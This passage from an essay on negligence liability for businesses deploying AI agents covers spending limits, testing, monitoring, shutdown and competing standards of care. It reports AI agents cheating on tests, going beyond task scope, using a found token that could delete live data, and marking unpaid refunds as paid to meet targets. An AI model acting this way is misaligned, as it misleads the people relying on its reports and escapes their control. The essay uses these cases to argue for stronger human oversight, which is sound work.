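The retailer could fairly reply that Gray Swan did not test refunds, and that a rate measured in selected scenarios does not predict how often an agent will cheat at work. Rates also vary between tests. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, from 475 runs each. AISI regards its figures as minimums because the AI model that looked for cheating may have missed some.

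A court would probably not require deployers to choose whichever model tops a ranking, since price, speed and skill at the actual task are also legitimate considerations. It would more likely ask whether deployers looked at the available evidence, tested the model on their own work, and had a good reason for accepting a known weakness. AISI found cheating in every model it tested, so even deployers who choose carefully would need other precautions.

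### Limits on authority

An employer that lets a new clerk approve unlimited payments takes an obvious risk, however honest the clerk seems. Companies usually set spending limits for employees and give them access only to the systems they need. A court would probably expect a company to restrict an AI agent at least as much, because a limit in the payment system works even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

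IMDA strongly prefers limits of this kind to written instructions. If an agent must not use a tool, its deployer should block access to the tool rather than just tell the agent not to use it. PocketOS's written safety rules would not have met this standard, because the token its agent found could still delete live data. As a rule of thumb, employees should also not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

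IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources authorizes a maximum total transfer and specifies which employees' records the agent may use. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. It also keeps salaries and bank details from the agent, which receives only reference numbers. With a similar arrangement, the retailer's agent could approve a refund to "the original account" but could not enter an account number, which would have prevented the misdirected refund in the original example.

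Some tasks may be too risky to delegate. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review is realistic. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos chose these limits itself, and no court has endorsed them, but they show that a deployer can limit an agent's authority and still keep most of its benefits.

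### Instructions and testing

Employers train new staff and often keep them on probation before trusting them with difficult work. For an AI agent, the equivalent is clear instructions, testing before launch and a gradual rollout. IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer, because an agent can reach the right result after using a tool it should have avoided. It also recommends repeating tests, since an agent may respond differently to the same request.

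A court could expect more testing of an AI agent than of a new employee, because software can be tested quickly and cheaply. If an agent makes a harmful error in 0.5% of small refunds, a retailer that tests it on 100 representative requests has about a 61% chance of seeing no errors. With 1,000 requests, that chance falls below 1%. Giving a new clerk 1,000 practice refunds would be impractical, but a retailer can easily run that many tests on an AI agent.

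Tests should include attempts to make the agent break its limits. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an AI system at the property company City Developments by logging in as employees with restricted access and gradually asking about information those employees were not allowed to see. In another trial, by Google and Singapore's government, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. Its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it received, so its operators had a specific instruction to correct.

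A retailer with several AI agents also has to test them together. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each could pass its own tests, but the first would still promise customers refunds that the second blocked.

Singapore's government technology agency began more cautiously when it introduced AI coding agents in October 2025. It limited their use to its own employees and lower-risk systems, and did not let them connect to external tools through a common protocol. It prepared central logging and other controls before expanding the program. A retailer could similarly let its agent process only refunds under £50 for a month before allowing larger ones. Courts may come to see an immediate full launch as careless if a gradual one would have been easy.

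### Monitoring in proportion to risk

Supervisors watch a trainee's dangerous tasks more closely than an experienced employee's routine work. Brokerage firms may already concentrate their reviews on the transactions most likely to break the rules, and IMDA's working group considered a similar approach for AI agents. Under that approach, routine, low-risk actions could go ahead with monitoring for exceptions, while important decisions would require a person's approval.

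It can be hard to tell which actions are important. IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval. If a court applied that literally, the retailer would have to review all 10,000 refunds, and most reviews would cost far more than the losses they prevented. But IMDA also describes a more autonomous arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. That fits the Hand formula better if the retailer bases the amount on evidence about errors in its refunds.

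Deployers should monitor their reviewers too, because people approve more errors as they get tired. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent makes few mistakes. If six of a month's 300 large refunds were harmful errors, alert reviewers would reject about four of them and tired reviewers about one. Chance could easily hide that difference in any one month.

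The retailer could get a clearer answer by planting 50 refund requests with known errors and no real money at stake. Alert reviewers would catch about 30 and tired ones only seven or eight. The retailer could then shorten shifts, reduce the number of reviews or switch to a hard limit. A court would probably give more weight to such a test than to a policy requiring employees to review every refund carefully.

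### Stopping the AI agent and responding to warnings

Just as an employer can send a dangerous worker home, a deployer needs to be able to stop an AI agent, and someone on duty must have the authority to do so. IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk, from a scheduled review of minor alerts to a pause or complete shutdown. If an agent needs approval and nobody is available, the system should refuse the action by default. This matters most at night and on weekends, when an agent can do thousands of tasks while its supervisors are away.

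Employers also keep personnel files and complaint records. For AI agents, IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and preventing anyone from deleting records of its failures. The logs should concentrate on high-risk actions, because a deployer that records everything may struggle to find important warnings. A court would probably expect the retailer to be able to show which agent issued a refund, under whose authority, and what information it used.

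Good records can count against a deployer that ignores them, just as complaints about a driver can count against an employer that ignores them. The ignored emails counted against Knight Capital in the same way. One customer's complaint about an AI agent may reveal an error that every copy is repeating. The deployer then has to decide whether to correct the instructions, restrict the agent or stop it while someone investigates.

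Correcting the single bad result may not be enough, because the target itself can encourage cheating. When Vaid told AI agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them could copy a teammate. If the retailer's agent is marking unpaid refunds as paid to meet a one-hour target, the retailer should pay the customer who complained, check other closed requests, and change the target.

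A court is unlikely to expect an organization to shut its agent down completely after every mistake. Suppose the retailer learns on Monday that its agent has sent one £20 refund to the wrong account. It could reasonably keep the agent running while it investigates. If it finds 200 similar errors on Tuesday and still lets the agent send money until Friday, the losses after Tuesday will be much harder to defend.

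### Three possible standards

Courts could use these elements to apply the ordinary standard of care in negligence, which can adapt to a small shop or a national bank. But a deployer may not know whether its precautions were enough until a jury decides after an accident.

A second standard courts could apply is the care of a competent professional in the field. In US medical malpractice cases, the profession's practices have traditionally set the standard, which gives custom more force than it had in *The T.J. Hooper*. *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is an exception. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but Washington's Supreme Court held two doctors liable for failing to test a younger woman, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

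A court applying a professional standard to the oversight of AI agents would first have to decide which profession's practices to use. A hospital that uses an agent to prescribe drugs employs doctors, pharmacists and software engineers, and none of those professions alone has an established practice for supervising it. For a retailer's refund department, there may be no relevant profession. A professional standard would work better for a law firm or hospital than for most deployers, at least until the people who manage AI agents develop accepted practices.

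The remaining possibility borrows from US securities regulation. Like a brokerage firm, a deployer would have a defense if it had a reasonably designed system of supervision and followed it. This would give companies more certainty and reward those that invest in good controls. But if the defense also covered claims over an employee's mistake, it could leave an injured person without compensation.

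The table gives the likely results if the missing or faulty precaution caused a customer a loss that negligence law can compensate.

| Situation | Ordinary care | Care of a competent professional | Reasonably designed system with a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer and all its rivals omit a cheap spending limit | Probably liable | Probably not liable, unless the court rejects the custom | Probably liable for poor design |
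| Managers know that employees ignore a good written system | Probably liable | Probably liable | Probably liable, because the defense fails |
| The system works well, but a reviewer carelessly approves an obvious error | Liable for the reviewer's negligence | Liable for the reviewer's negligence | Depends on whether the defense covers vicarious liability |
| Everyone takes proper care, but the AI agent makes an error | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |

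Ordinary care is the most likely standard for retailers and similar businesses, because courts already apply it and do not need new legislation. Professional standards will probably remain important when AI agents do medical or legal work. Legislators would probably have to create any general defense for well-designed systems and decide whether it protects a deployer only from regulatory penalties or also from claims for damages.

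A defense based on a fixed list of precautions could also become outdated quickly. Suppose the program that checks refund accounts had cost £20,000 a month when the retailer launched its AI agent. The retailer could reasonably have done without it, since it would have prevented only £4,570 in losses across small and large refunds. Once the price falls to £300, a court applying the standard of ordinary care could expect the retailer to buy it, even if no regulator has updated the list.
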